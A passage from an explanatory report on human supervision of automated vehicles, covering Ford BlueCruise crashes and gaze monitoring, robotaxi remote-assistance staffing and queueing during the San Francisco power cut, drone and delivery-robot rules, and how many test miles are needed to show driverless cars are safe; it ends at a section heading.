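Eight days later, at 3:16 am, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. One of the cars had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. As in San Antonio, neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered to avoid the crash.

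The Ford's software classed its driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the impact, with high confidence. But a picture from the camera two seconds before the impact shows her holding what appears to be a phone. To find out how both could be true, investigators sat another person in the same model and asked him to look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road. The software consistently classed him as looking at the windscreen. The camera faces the driver and measures the direction of their gaze, so it can't record what lies between the driver's eyes and the road.

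The NTSB considers it likely that the driver was using her phone but could not prove it. Phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and they would not show app use. The car had alerted her for looking away 26 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver impaired. Cannabis may have worsened her impairment. A drunk driver can still keep her eyes on the road, so a system that checks only where she is looking may never issue an alert.

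Speed also cut the time she had to respond. The car was doing about 71 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit, and the curve of the road gave her a clear view of about 160 metres. At 45 mph, a driver could wait about 6.5 seconds after the stopped cars came into view, then brake hard and still stop in time. At 71 mph, she had 2.8 seconds. She may have had less, because a car ahead of her could have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them shortly before she reached them.

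Ford offered cruise control that follows the posted speed limit, but drivers did not have to use it with BlueCruise, and the driver apparently had it switched off. Using it at its most permissive setting would have made little difference. That setting let the car exceed the limit by 20 mph, and at 65 mph there would have been only about 3.4 seconds to start braking.

The NTSB attributed the crash to her impairment and to distraction caused by her overreliance on the automation. It listed her speed and Ford's failure to build speed control properly into BlueCruise as contributing factors. Since she was drunk and speeding, this crash is weaker evidence against gaze monitoring than the San Antonio crash, where police found no sign that the Ford's driver had been drinking.

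### Standards in Europe and the United States

European law now requires every new car to monitor its driver, while the United States has no standard for how such a system must perform.

| | Who has to comply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU law | Makers of all new vehicles since July 2026, and of new models since 2024 | Monitoring gaze and warning distracted drivers, with or without automation on |
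| Euro NCAP | Carmakers that want a top safety rating | Long glances away, repeated short glances, and phone use |
| IIHS, a US research institute funded by insurers | Nobody, but it publishes ratings | Accuracy of eye and head tracking, detection of a phone-like object, and resistance to attempts to fool the hands-on check |
| US federal rules | Nobody | No performance standard for driver monitoring |

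As the EU began to require a camera that watches the driver, US officials were considering whether driverless cars still needed a steering wheel. Popa (2026), in *US may scrap the steering-wheel rule for driverless cars*, describes these as opposite bets on safety. The two policies apply to different vehicles, since a Level 4 car has no driver to monitor, but Americans also own millions of cars whose drivers need monitoring.

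The gap in US rules dates back to at least 2020, when the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to work together on performance standards for driver monitoring. NHTSA later told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest and that NHTSA could write the standards alone. NHTSA presented its first research results in November 2025.

In March 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation. The monitoring systems would have to warn drivers about repeated short glances away, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in front of it, and time their alerts to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars, keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and set tighter limits on speeding. It also asked the US Department of Transportation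 to write guidelines for Level 2 systems in general.

The NTSB can only recommend changes. Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration", according to CarPro, a motoring site. NHTSA has the power to act. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates probe into Ford’s BlueCruise following fatal crashes* reports that the regulator upgraded its investigation of 129,222 Fords to the stage required before any recall. That investigation was still open when the NTSB published its findings, according to ArcaMax.

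Automatic emergency braking can protect people even when the driver is not watching. The brakes did not engage in either Ford, and Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems to recognise a stationary car reliably at such speeds at night. According to the NTSB, a new federal standard covers these conditions. But NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a move to give carmakers two more years to comply. US drivers will therefore wait longer for a safeguard that could make up for weak monitoring.

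### The Tesla Autopilot recall

NHTSA has already pressed one carmaker to strengthen its driver monitoring. CBT News reports that Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2 million vehicles to add safeguards to its driver assistance. A software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on the steering feature, and suspended that feature for people who repeatedly ignored warnings.

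NHTSA closed the investigation behind the recall in April 2024. The agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse appeared to have played a part. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for a system they could use so freely, and that people expected Autopilot to do more than it could.

At the same time, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars had continued to crash after receiving the update, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Even a good remedy would not prevent every crash, so to judge this one, NHTSA would need to compare crashes per mile with Autopilot on before and after the update.

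Carmakers also have a commercial reason to reduce alerts, which annoy customers. In a letter to Tesla, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, questioned a function that appeared to suggest Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a more capable Level 2 system, to drivers who seemed drowsy. She warned that this could encourage people to use the system when they were unable to supervise it. She also pointed to public statements by Tesla and its representatives that updates would reduce the need for driver attention and bring fewer "nags". Tesla still told drivers in its manuals to stay attentive at all times.

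### Whether alerts prevent crashes

An alert can make a driver look up, but the driver still has to recognise the danger and act in time. Drivers who look away less should crash less, other things being equal. In a simulator study of manual driving that the NTSB cites, a hazard appeared as drivers looked up from a glance into the car. Those who had glanced for more than 1.6 seconds took two seconds to respond, and some crashed, while those who had glanced for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds, and none crashed. This is good evidence that long glances are dangerous, though the study did not test alerts.

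The road studies that the NTSB cites measure where drivers look and what else they do, not how often they crash, and US crash records are too incomplete to fill that gap. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but they can only report the crashes they know about. Tesla submitted 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total, largely because its cars transmit crash data to the company. Ford submitted 35, and it learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum. Differences between these totals therefore mostly reflect which companies hear about their crashes, rather than whose monitoring works best.

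Drivers may also adapt to the alerts. In a study of people using a Level 2 system that monitored steering torque, drivers were warned to put their hands back on the wheel every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. At that rate, the warning seems more like a routine part of the journey than an alarm. A driver who nudges the wheel each time has learned to silence the warning but may not be paying any more attention to the road.

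The alerts may even make looking away seem safer, because a driver who expects a warning after five seconds can feel free to look away until then. This is a guess about motives, but it fits the glances in San Antonio. It also fits an IIHS survey of owners of cars with Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. The owners said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and that they thought this was safer than doing them while driving manually. The share who felt comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% for one manufacturer to 52% for another. The survey can't show how much of this confidence came from the monitoring.

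### What train drivers do out of habit

Railways faced this problem long before carmakers did. Many trains have a vigilance device, such as a dead man's handle or pedal, which the driver must keep operating or press when reminded. If the driver stops responding, the train brakes. The device works well when a driver has collapsed, but it is much less useful when the driver is awake and no longer paying attention. Early studies found that this was because drivers learned to respond automatically.

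*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka et al., 2026) tested 14 professional train drivers in a simulator. Each drove for 15 minutes before and after an hour-long, tiring memory task. Their average self-rated sleepiness rose from 3.2 to 5.5 on a nine-point scale. Yet they missed about as many reminders from the dead man's handle on the second drive as on the first, with averages of 0.43 and 0.47.

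One would expect these results if drivers responded out of habit, but the sample was small, and none of the changes Bosch and colleagues measured was statistically significant. The memory task may also cause a different kind of fatigue from hours of uneventful monitoring. Nobody measured whether the drivers had become worse at noticing hazards, so they may have missed few reminders because they were still alert enough to drive well.

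Bosch and colleagues also looked for signs of fatigue that drivers could not produce or hide by habit. On the second drive, drivers breathed more slowly and the intervals between their heartbeats varied more, both of which suggest lower arousal. The same pattern appeared in a separate group of six drivers on a real railway, and Bosch and colleagues recommend both measures for future monitoring. Blink duration, which a camera can measure, did not change.

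A chest strap might therefore detect a sleepy driver whom a gaze camera would miss, but it would not help with a wide-awake driver who sees a stopped car and assumes the automation will brake.

### The carmakers' case

Ford can point to many crash-free miles with BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that customers reached the billion-mile mark in autumn 2026, five years after the launch. Ford put more than half a million cars with BlueCruise on the road in 2025, 80% more than the year before. Drivers like the feature, and the company says it helps them arrive more relaxed.

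Ford also notes that the NTSB found no defect in how BlueCruise functions, and describes the system as comparable to those of many other carmakers. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of a camera and a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone, and approves of the way Ford restricts hands-free driving to mapped motorways. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably against its rivals. Since version 1.4, drivers have had to keep automatic emergency braking on to use BlueCruise, according to ArcaMax.

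Some of this is persuasive. People also drive cars without automation while looking at screens or after drinking, so two crashes can't show that BlueCruise makes driving more dangerous, but the billion miles can't show that it makes driving safer either. Ford had reported three fatal crashes involving its Level 2 systems by the end of 2025, but that count may be incomplete and includes hands-on driving. A fair test would compare hands-free driving with manual driving by similar people on the same motorways. Even that would not show how closely the drivers were watching, because nearly every lapse of attention ends without a crash.

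Better automation may also make it harder to keep drivers engaged. According to Dnistran, version 1.4 runs eight times longer than the first version before disengaging. The NTSB cites research comparing systems from the same carmaker, which found that drivers did other things considerably more when a newer system could steer for longer without interruption. Drivers of the newest Fords may therefore need better monitoring than the drivers in the two crashes had. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that the NTSB found even the latest version would not have prevented those crashes.

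The NTSB would prefer systems that keep drivers involved, with monitoring as a backup. One way is to share the steering, so that the driver can adjust the car's position in the lane without switching the automation off. The car then follows the lane less precisely, but the NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged, much as Pipkorn and colleagues expected. Shared steering works only while drivers have their hands on the wheel, though, and carmakers are charging extra for systems that let them take their hands off, such as BlueCruise, which costs $495 a year by subscription.

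## Supervising many machines from a distance

A driverless taxi has no driver whose attention a camera could check, and hiring one remote worker to watch each car would cost about as much as a driver. That worker would also spend hours watching uneventful driving, as Uber's safety drivers did, but over a video link. Fleet operators therefore let their cars drive unwatched and rely on the software to send an alert when a car needs help.

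### How requests replace watching

Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, told the US senator Edward Markey that a lorry might send a request when it meets an unusual road closure. At Motional, a robotaxi company, the car stops and sends a remote agent its proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as changing lanes twice to get round a blocked pick-up area. The tasks of Waymo's agents range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Each exchange typically lasts only seconds, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request.

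Answering requests avoids much of the vigilance problem, because the agent doesn't have to spot a rare signal among thousands of harmless events. Agents can still get tired, and companies manage fatigue differently. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility, another driverless-vehicle company, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work.

The agent also starts each request without having seen the previous minute of the journey. A safety driver who has been paying attention already knows that a cyclist is behind a parked van, but a remote agent has to work this out from the cameras.

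### How many machines one person can handle

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines one person can handle at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two lengths of time. In its usual form, the formula is:

fan-out = NT/IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine works acceptably without anyone's attention. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person then spends getting it ready to work alone again. While one machine runs unattended, the person can deal with NT/IT others, for a total of NT/IT + 1 machines.

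If a robotaxi drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 60, so 50 people could look after 3,000 cars. A pavement delivery robot that runs for ten minutes between crossings and needs two minutes of help at each has a fan-out of only six.

These numbers are upper limits. The formula assumes that the person is never idle and that no two machines need help at the same moment. It also leaves out the time a person needs to understand a new scene, unless the researcher counts that as part of the interaction. If understanding the scene adds 30 seconds to each robotaxi request, the fan-out falls from 60 to about 40, and the fleet needs about 75 people instead of 50.

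*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added three kinds of waiting to the formula for how many drones one operator can supervise. A drone may wait while the operator works out what is happening, while the operator deals with other drones, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. In the paper's simulation, including these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, and failure to notice caused most of the loss. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

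### When requests arrive faster than answers

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty to support 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. The fleet drove just over four million miles a week, so if cars averaged 15 mph, only about 1,600 were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. Waymo provided over 400,000 rides a week, so even if its agents were never idle, they could have spent no more than about 1.8 minutes on the average ride.

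The fleet has grown since then. Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites an October 2026 report that Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars and aimed for 8,000 by the end of the year. At 43 cars per agent, Waymo would need about 93 agents on duty for 4,000 cars and about 470 for 20,000. Waymo told Markey that its cars send fewer requests for help per mile as the software improves, so it may need fewer agents than this.

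No company has disclosed how often its cars request help, so the table uses assumed rates. It treats all 3,000 cars as driving and any of the 70 agents as able to answer any request. Requests arrive at random, and each takes a minute on average.

| Requests per car per hour | Agents needed to keep up | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | About 1 in 200 | Under 0.1 seconds |
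| 1.3 | 65 | About 4 in 10 | 5 seconds |
| 1.38 | 69 | Nearly 9 in 10 | About 50 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

With one request per car per hour, 50 of the 70 agents are busy on average and almost nobody waits. The wait stays short until nearly all the agents are busy, then rises steeply. Between the second and third rows, requests increase by 6%, but the average wait becomes about ten times longer.

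If requests triple, 9,000 arrive every hour and the agents can answer only 4,200. In this simple model, the queue grows by 80 requests a minute without limit. In a real fleet, a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests, so with these numbers the queue would level off at about 1,500 cars, half the fleet, each waiting about 22 minutes. Even a ten-minute surge would leave about 600 cars waiting, and agents would need more than 20 minutes to clear them after the rate returned to normal.

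Agents' performance may also decline before they run out of time. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel redirect 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight. With 16, performance and situational awareness dropped significantly. Cummings and Guerlain suggest that performance suffers once people are busy more than about 70% of the time, and agents in the first row of the table are busy 71% of the time. Answering a robotaxi's question differs from redirecting a missile, so the threshold may not carry over exactly, but a company that keeps its agents fully occupied will probably see more mistakes as well as queues.

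Companies can reduce the load on their remote agents. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests themselves before an agent answers. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks how busy its agents are and will take robotaxis out of service or bring in more agents if necessary. Taking cars out of service works only if the company acts before the queue builds up, since a car that is already stuck still needs an answer.

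The table also assumes that cars' requests for help are independent of each other. This is roughly true on an ordinary day, because one car encounters a fallen branch and another a badly parked van. But a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to request help with the same problem at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for an agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

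Waymo (2026) gives its account of the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services. Some lights had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

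Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other cases, which happened at least 63 times according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Waymo's figure counts stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once, though SFCTA's summary describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo adds that not all the stops were at dark traffic lights and that some had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

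Most of the cars' encounters with dark traffic lights went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. It also says that the company introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The requests were manageable when the fleet was small, but the larger fleet sent more than the agents could handle.

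*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that officials used records and public calls to identify 42 incidents involving driverless cars in the city between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new rides but didn't move cars already blocking a road.

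Waymo's dedicated line for emergency crews was overloaded too. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building, and firefighters had to move a third at the substation where the power cut began. The city does not say whether the ambulance delay harmed a patient, and it warns that its records probably miss many incidents because staff were busy with the emergency.

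The line had also failed on a smaller scale six months earlier. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests that a shortage of agents may not have been the only problem. He speculates that handling a queue poorly, such as by assigning requests in the wrong order, could cause delays to spiral. Some of the robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent might have had to free one particular car first. A system that treats each car's request separately would not find the right order. Smith also says that a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for a human, in a way that a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4.

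Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a power cut. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that cars in such a region no longer need to contact an agent at a dark light.

The second change should help more, because it removes the requests instead of answering them faster. It does little for other events that could affect many cars at once. The city mentions earthquakes, gas leaks and blocked evacuation routes, and wants regulators to make companies write emergency plans and rehearse them with local agencies. Waymo told the commission that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issues requiring new rules. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the two fan-out studies above, disagrees.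 She thinks the power cut highlights the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

Outsiders cannot easily judge whether Waymo now has enough agents. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to give its current ratio of agents to cars or say when it would expand its capacity to respond.

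### A wrong answer in Austin

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, three weeks after the power cut. A Waymo car sent the right query and received an answer in time, but still illegally passed a school bus that was loading students.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus was picking up children on a road with two lanes in each direction and a central turning lane. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, which in Texas requires drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and stopped before any other vehicle did. It then sent an agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms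 were still out.

Nobody was hurt. Human drivers also passed the bus. Six vehicles did so in all, including three after the Waymo car had stopped and a fourth just before the agent replied. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered wrongly. The agent may have had a poor view, answered too quickly or misunderstood the question. Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, so they have some reason to hurry, but nothing published shows that haste caused this mistake.

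All seven companies that Markey questioned said their software would ignore a dangerous suggestion. Waymo points to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. This works because the car can check for itself whether the path is clear.

In Austin, the car could not check the agent's answer so easily. It had requested help because its software could not determine with confidence whether the bus's signals were active. A car can reject a path that leads into a cyclist it has detected, but it has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question its software could not resolve. Software can still limit the damage from a wrong answer, for example by keeping the car stopped whenever it detects a stop arm, or by consulting a second agent when the first answer conflicts with the camera images.

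Help on request therefore works only if the car sends a request when it needs help and the agent answers correctly. If a car sends a request in 95% of the situations where it needs help, and agents answer 98% of those requests correctly, the car gets a correct answer in about 93% of the situations. Hiring more agents shortens the queue but doesn't help in the 5% of situations where the car sends no request.

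A wrong answer can also make a safe situation dangerous. The car had already stopped for the bus. If nobody had replied, it would presumably have stayed there, holding up traffic but breaking no law. Like the watchers discussed earlier, agents are useful only if they prevent more harm than they cause. The software also had trouble with school buses, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles over the problem a month before.

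### What companies told Senator Markey

Senator Edward J. Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office summarises the replies in *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles receive help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the number of requests is a poor measure of how well the software drives. May Mobility argued that companies count requests differently, so comparing their numbers could mislead. Motional said that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%. That shows progress on one kind of problem, but the company did not say whether the total number of interactions had gone up or down.

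Markey's office wants the rates because it sees frequent help as a sign that the cars are less autonomous than advertised. The rates would be more useful for judging whether a company has enough staff. They are a doubtful measure of how well a car drives, since a car that rarely requests help may be very capable or may fail to detect when it is in trouble. To distinguish the two cases, regulators would also need to know how often cars made mistakes without requesting help.

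The companies said more about communication delay and about whether staff can drive a vehicle remotely.

| Company | One-way delay, in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140, and 500 at worst | No |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to it | No |
| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
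| Waymo | 150 for US staff, 250 for staff abroad | Only a short 2 mph nudge, never used outside training by February 2026 |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | No |

Delay matters most in remote driving. If video takes 300 milliseconds to arrive and a command takes as long to go back, a car at 30 mph travels eight metres before it can respond to an event, even if the remote driver reacts instantly. At 10 mph it travels 2.7 metres. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's staff can take control only when the car is stationary or moving at up to 2 mph, and the software then limits their speed. The company says remote control lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive.

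In remote assistance, a network delay of a few hundred milliseconds is a small part of the total response time. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent presumably spends most of that time looking at the scene and choosing a reply. In San Francisco, the queue for assistance delayed cars by far more than the network could have. A slow link could still give an agent an outdated picture, and no US standard limits this delay. Most of the companies say their vehicles will stop safely if the link fails.

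Markey's office also objects to Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, who make up about half its agents and need a Philippine driving licence but not a US one. No other company in the inquiry uses staff overseas. Waymo replies that these agents learn the local traffic rules for the places they serve and that a specialist team in the United States handles collisions and other emergencies. The concern is reasonable, since traffic rules differ between countries, but the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or the lack of a US licence contributed to that mistake. An agent in Michigan would normally have had the shorter of Waymo's two delays, so distance is unlikely to explain the mistake.

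### Drones

Research on one person controlling several aircraft began well before robotaxis. In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2005), Dixon, Wickens and Chang had 36 licensed pilots fly one or two simulated drones. They had to steer a course, search for targets and watch the aircraft's systems at the same time. An autopilot helped with both flying and searching, and audible alerts about system faults helped the pilots both notice the faults and complete the mission. Automating one task left them more attention for the others.

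Those aids worked reliably in the experiment. With aids that sometimes fail, operators could become complacent, as participants did in Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator, and miss faults that trigger no alert.

How operators receive information also matters. The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, in which 18 people rated a simulated drone harder to monitor than a ground vehicle, also tested a vest that vibrated to show where other vehicles were approaching from. Participants used screens alone, the vest alone, or both. They rated their awareness higher whenever they had the vest, but did not rate their workload higher.

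The other vehicles started about 50 metres away and closed in at 15 metres a second, so participants had a little over three seconds to work out what was happening. But each person monitored only one vehicle at a time and did not have to control it, so the experiment can't show how many drones a person could supervise or whether wearing the vest would help them prevent more collisions. It is also unclear how a vest would work for ten drones, since each vibration would have to show which drone was in danger as well as the direction of the approaching vehicle.

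Part 107, the main US rules for commercial flights of small drones, forbids one person from flying more than one drone at a time and requires someone to keep the drone in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both rules, and drone delivery companies have relied on special approvals to fly drones out of sight.

In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, a company would be responsible for the whole operation and would appoint an operations supervisor. Flight coordinators would oversee largely automated flights and intervene through simple commands instead of flying by hand. Robotaxi companies work in a similar way, but a drone can't wait in the air for help as long as a car can wait at a junction. If a drone has five minutes of battery left and help is ten minutes away, it has to land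 on its own.

### Delivery robots and other mobile machines

Pavement delivery robots move slowly and can usually stop without causing much danger, so one person can reasonably look after several. Stopping is less safe halfway across a road. If ten robots each spend one minute in ten at a crossing, at independent times, two or more will be crossing at once about 26% of the time, so an operator who must watch every crossing will often have to watch more than one. The company could make robots wait on the pavement until the operator is free, which would delay deliveries but keep the queue out of the road.

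Washington State's 2019 law on delivery robots requires an operator to control or monitor the robot, but it does not limit how many robots one operator can supervise. Under a loose reading of "monitoring," a company could comply by having one person watch a wall of screens. The law does not require evidence that this person would notice a robot in trouble.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from January 2027, has more detailed requirements for autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse trucks. Where relevant, a machine must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from it at a distance. Under the regulation, this surveillance is non-permanent, so the supervisor doesn't have to watch the whole time. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

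The supervisor may use this function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. The supervisor must be able to see the machine's movement and working area, directly or through cameras, and its protective devices must be working. These limits reduce the harm that a mistaken supervisor can do. The view of the working area matters because wrongly restarting a warehouse truck could hurt somebody, whereas wrongly stopping it delays a delivery.

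The regulation also requires the machine to alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that need intervention. It does not specify how many machines one person may supervise. A manufacturer that expects one person to supervise 20 trucks would need to know how often several alerts arrive at once, for example when a warehouse loses its wireless network, and how often a truck gets into danger without sending an alert.

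## How much test driving would be enough

If a developer can't count on a person to catch a machine's mistakes, it has to show before release that dangerous mistakes are rare. The obvious way is to run the machine for a long time and count what goes wrong, but measuring the rate of road deaths this way takes far more driving than a test fleet can do.

### Miles without a death

Suppose harmful events happen at random, at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is:

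exp(−rn)

If a car completes so many miles that this chance is only 5%, a true rate of r or higher becomes hard to believe. The chance reaches 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a developer therefore needs about this many miles without an event:

n = 3/r

The formula also works in reverse. After n miles without an event, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n.

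*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, so driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they do better. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

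The requirement has hardly changed since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, which puts the distance at 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles. But the first half of a year can be safer than the second. In 2025 the first-half rate was 1.05, according to the *Early Estimate*.

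Even a car safer than human drivers would often fail this test. A car that kills half as many people per mile as human drivers do has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one that kills a tenth as many has a 74% chance. A single death raises the required distance from 3/r to about 4.7/r, or from 275 million to 435 million miles.

### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

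Kalra and Paddock also estimated that cars would have to drive billions of miles before anyone could measure their death rate fairly precisely, or prove that they are 20% safer than human drivers.

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
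| What the rate is, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If a fleet has x deaths, the margin of error in its measured fatality rate is about 1.96/√x of that rate. A 20% margin requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers.

To prove an improvement, the developer has to distinguish two similar numbers. If h is the human rate and a is the automated car's rate, the required distance is:

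n = a × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (h − a)²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer, the required distance n is 11.3 billion miles. Human drivers would kill about 124 people over that distance, and the car would kill about 99. Counts of this size vary by ten or so by chance.

Large improvements are much easier to prove than small ones. Proving that a car halved the death rate would take about 1.1 billion miles of test driving, whereas proving a 5% reduction would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release, at least for deaths and injuries.

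Fleets have grown well beyond 100 cars since then. Waymo's cars were driving four million miles a week in early 2026. At that rate, they would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months, although 11.3 billion would take 54 years. But Waymo collects these miles while carrying the public, so it can't use them to decide whether to release the cars.

### What a mile is worth

The formulas assume that the machine stays the same. But an update can remove one fault and introduce another, and the miles driven before it are evidence about software that no longer runs. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives a total of 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so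 more than a third of the miles came from the latest six months. Even at four million miles a week, a version that ran for three months would cover only about 52 million.

Cars in a fleet also share software faults. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but one unusual event can trigger the same fault in hundreds of cars, as the dark traffic lights did in San Francisco. The formulas assume that events are independent, so a long clean record can't rule out a disaster in conditions the fleet has never encountered. Shared software also means that one repair can fix every car.

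A mileage total counts easy miles as much as hard ones, so a developer could reach an impressive total by choosing quiet roads. Suppose a car drives 275 million miles without a death, 1% of them in heavy rain. Its death rate in heavy rain could still be 100 times the national average, because it has driven only 2.75 million miles in those conditions.

The death rate for human driving is uncertain too. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the non-profit National Safety Council, puts it at 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles for that period, compared with NHTSA's 1.02. The rate also varies by city, district and type of road, so a robotaxi that stays on city streets should be compared with people driving on those streets.

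For less serious crashes, unreported cases matter more. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone are never reported to police. But driverless car companies have had to report even minor contacts to NHTSA. Counting the unreported injury crashes raises human drivers' injury crash rate by nearly half, which makes any driverless car look better by comparison.

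### Miles with a person watching

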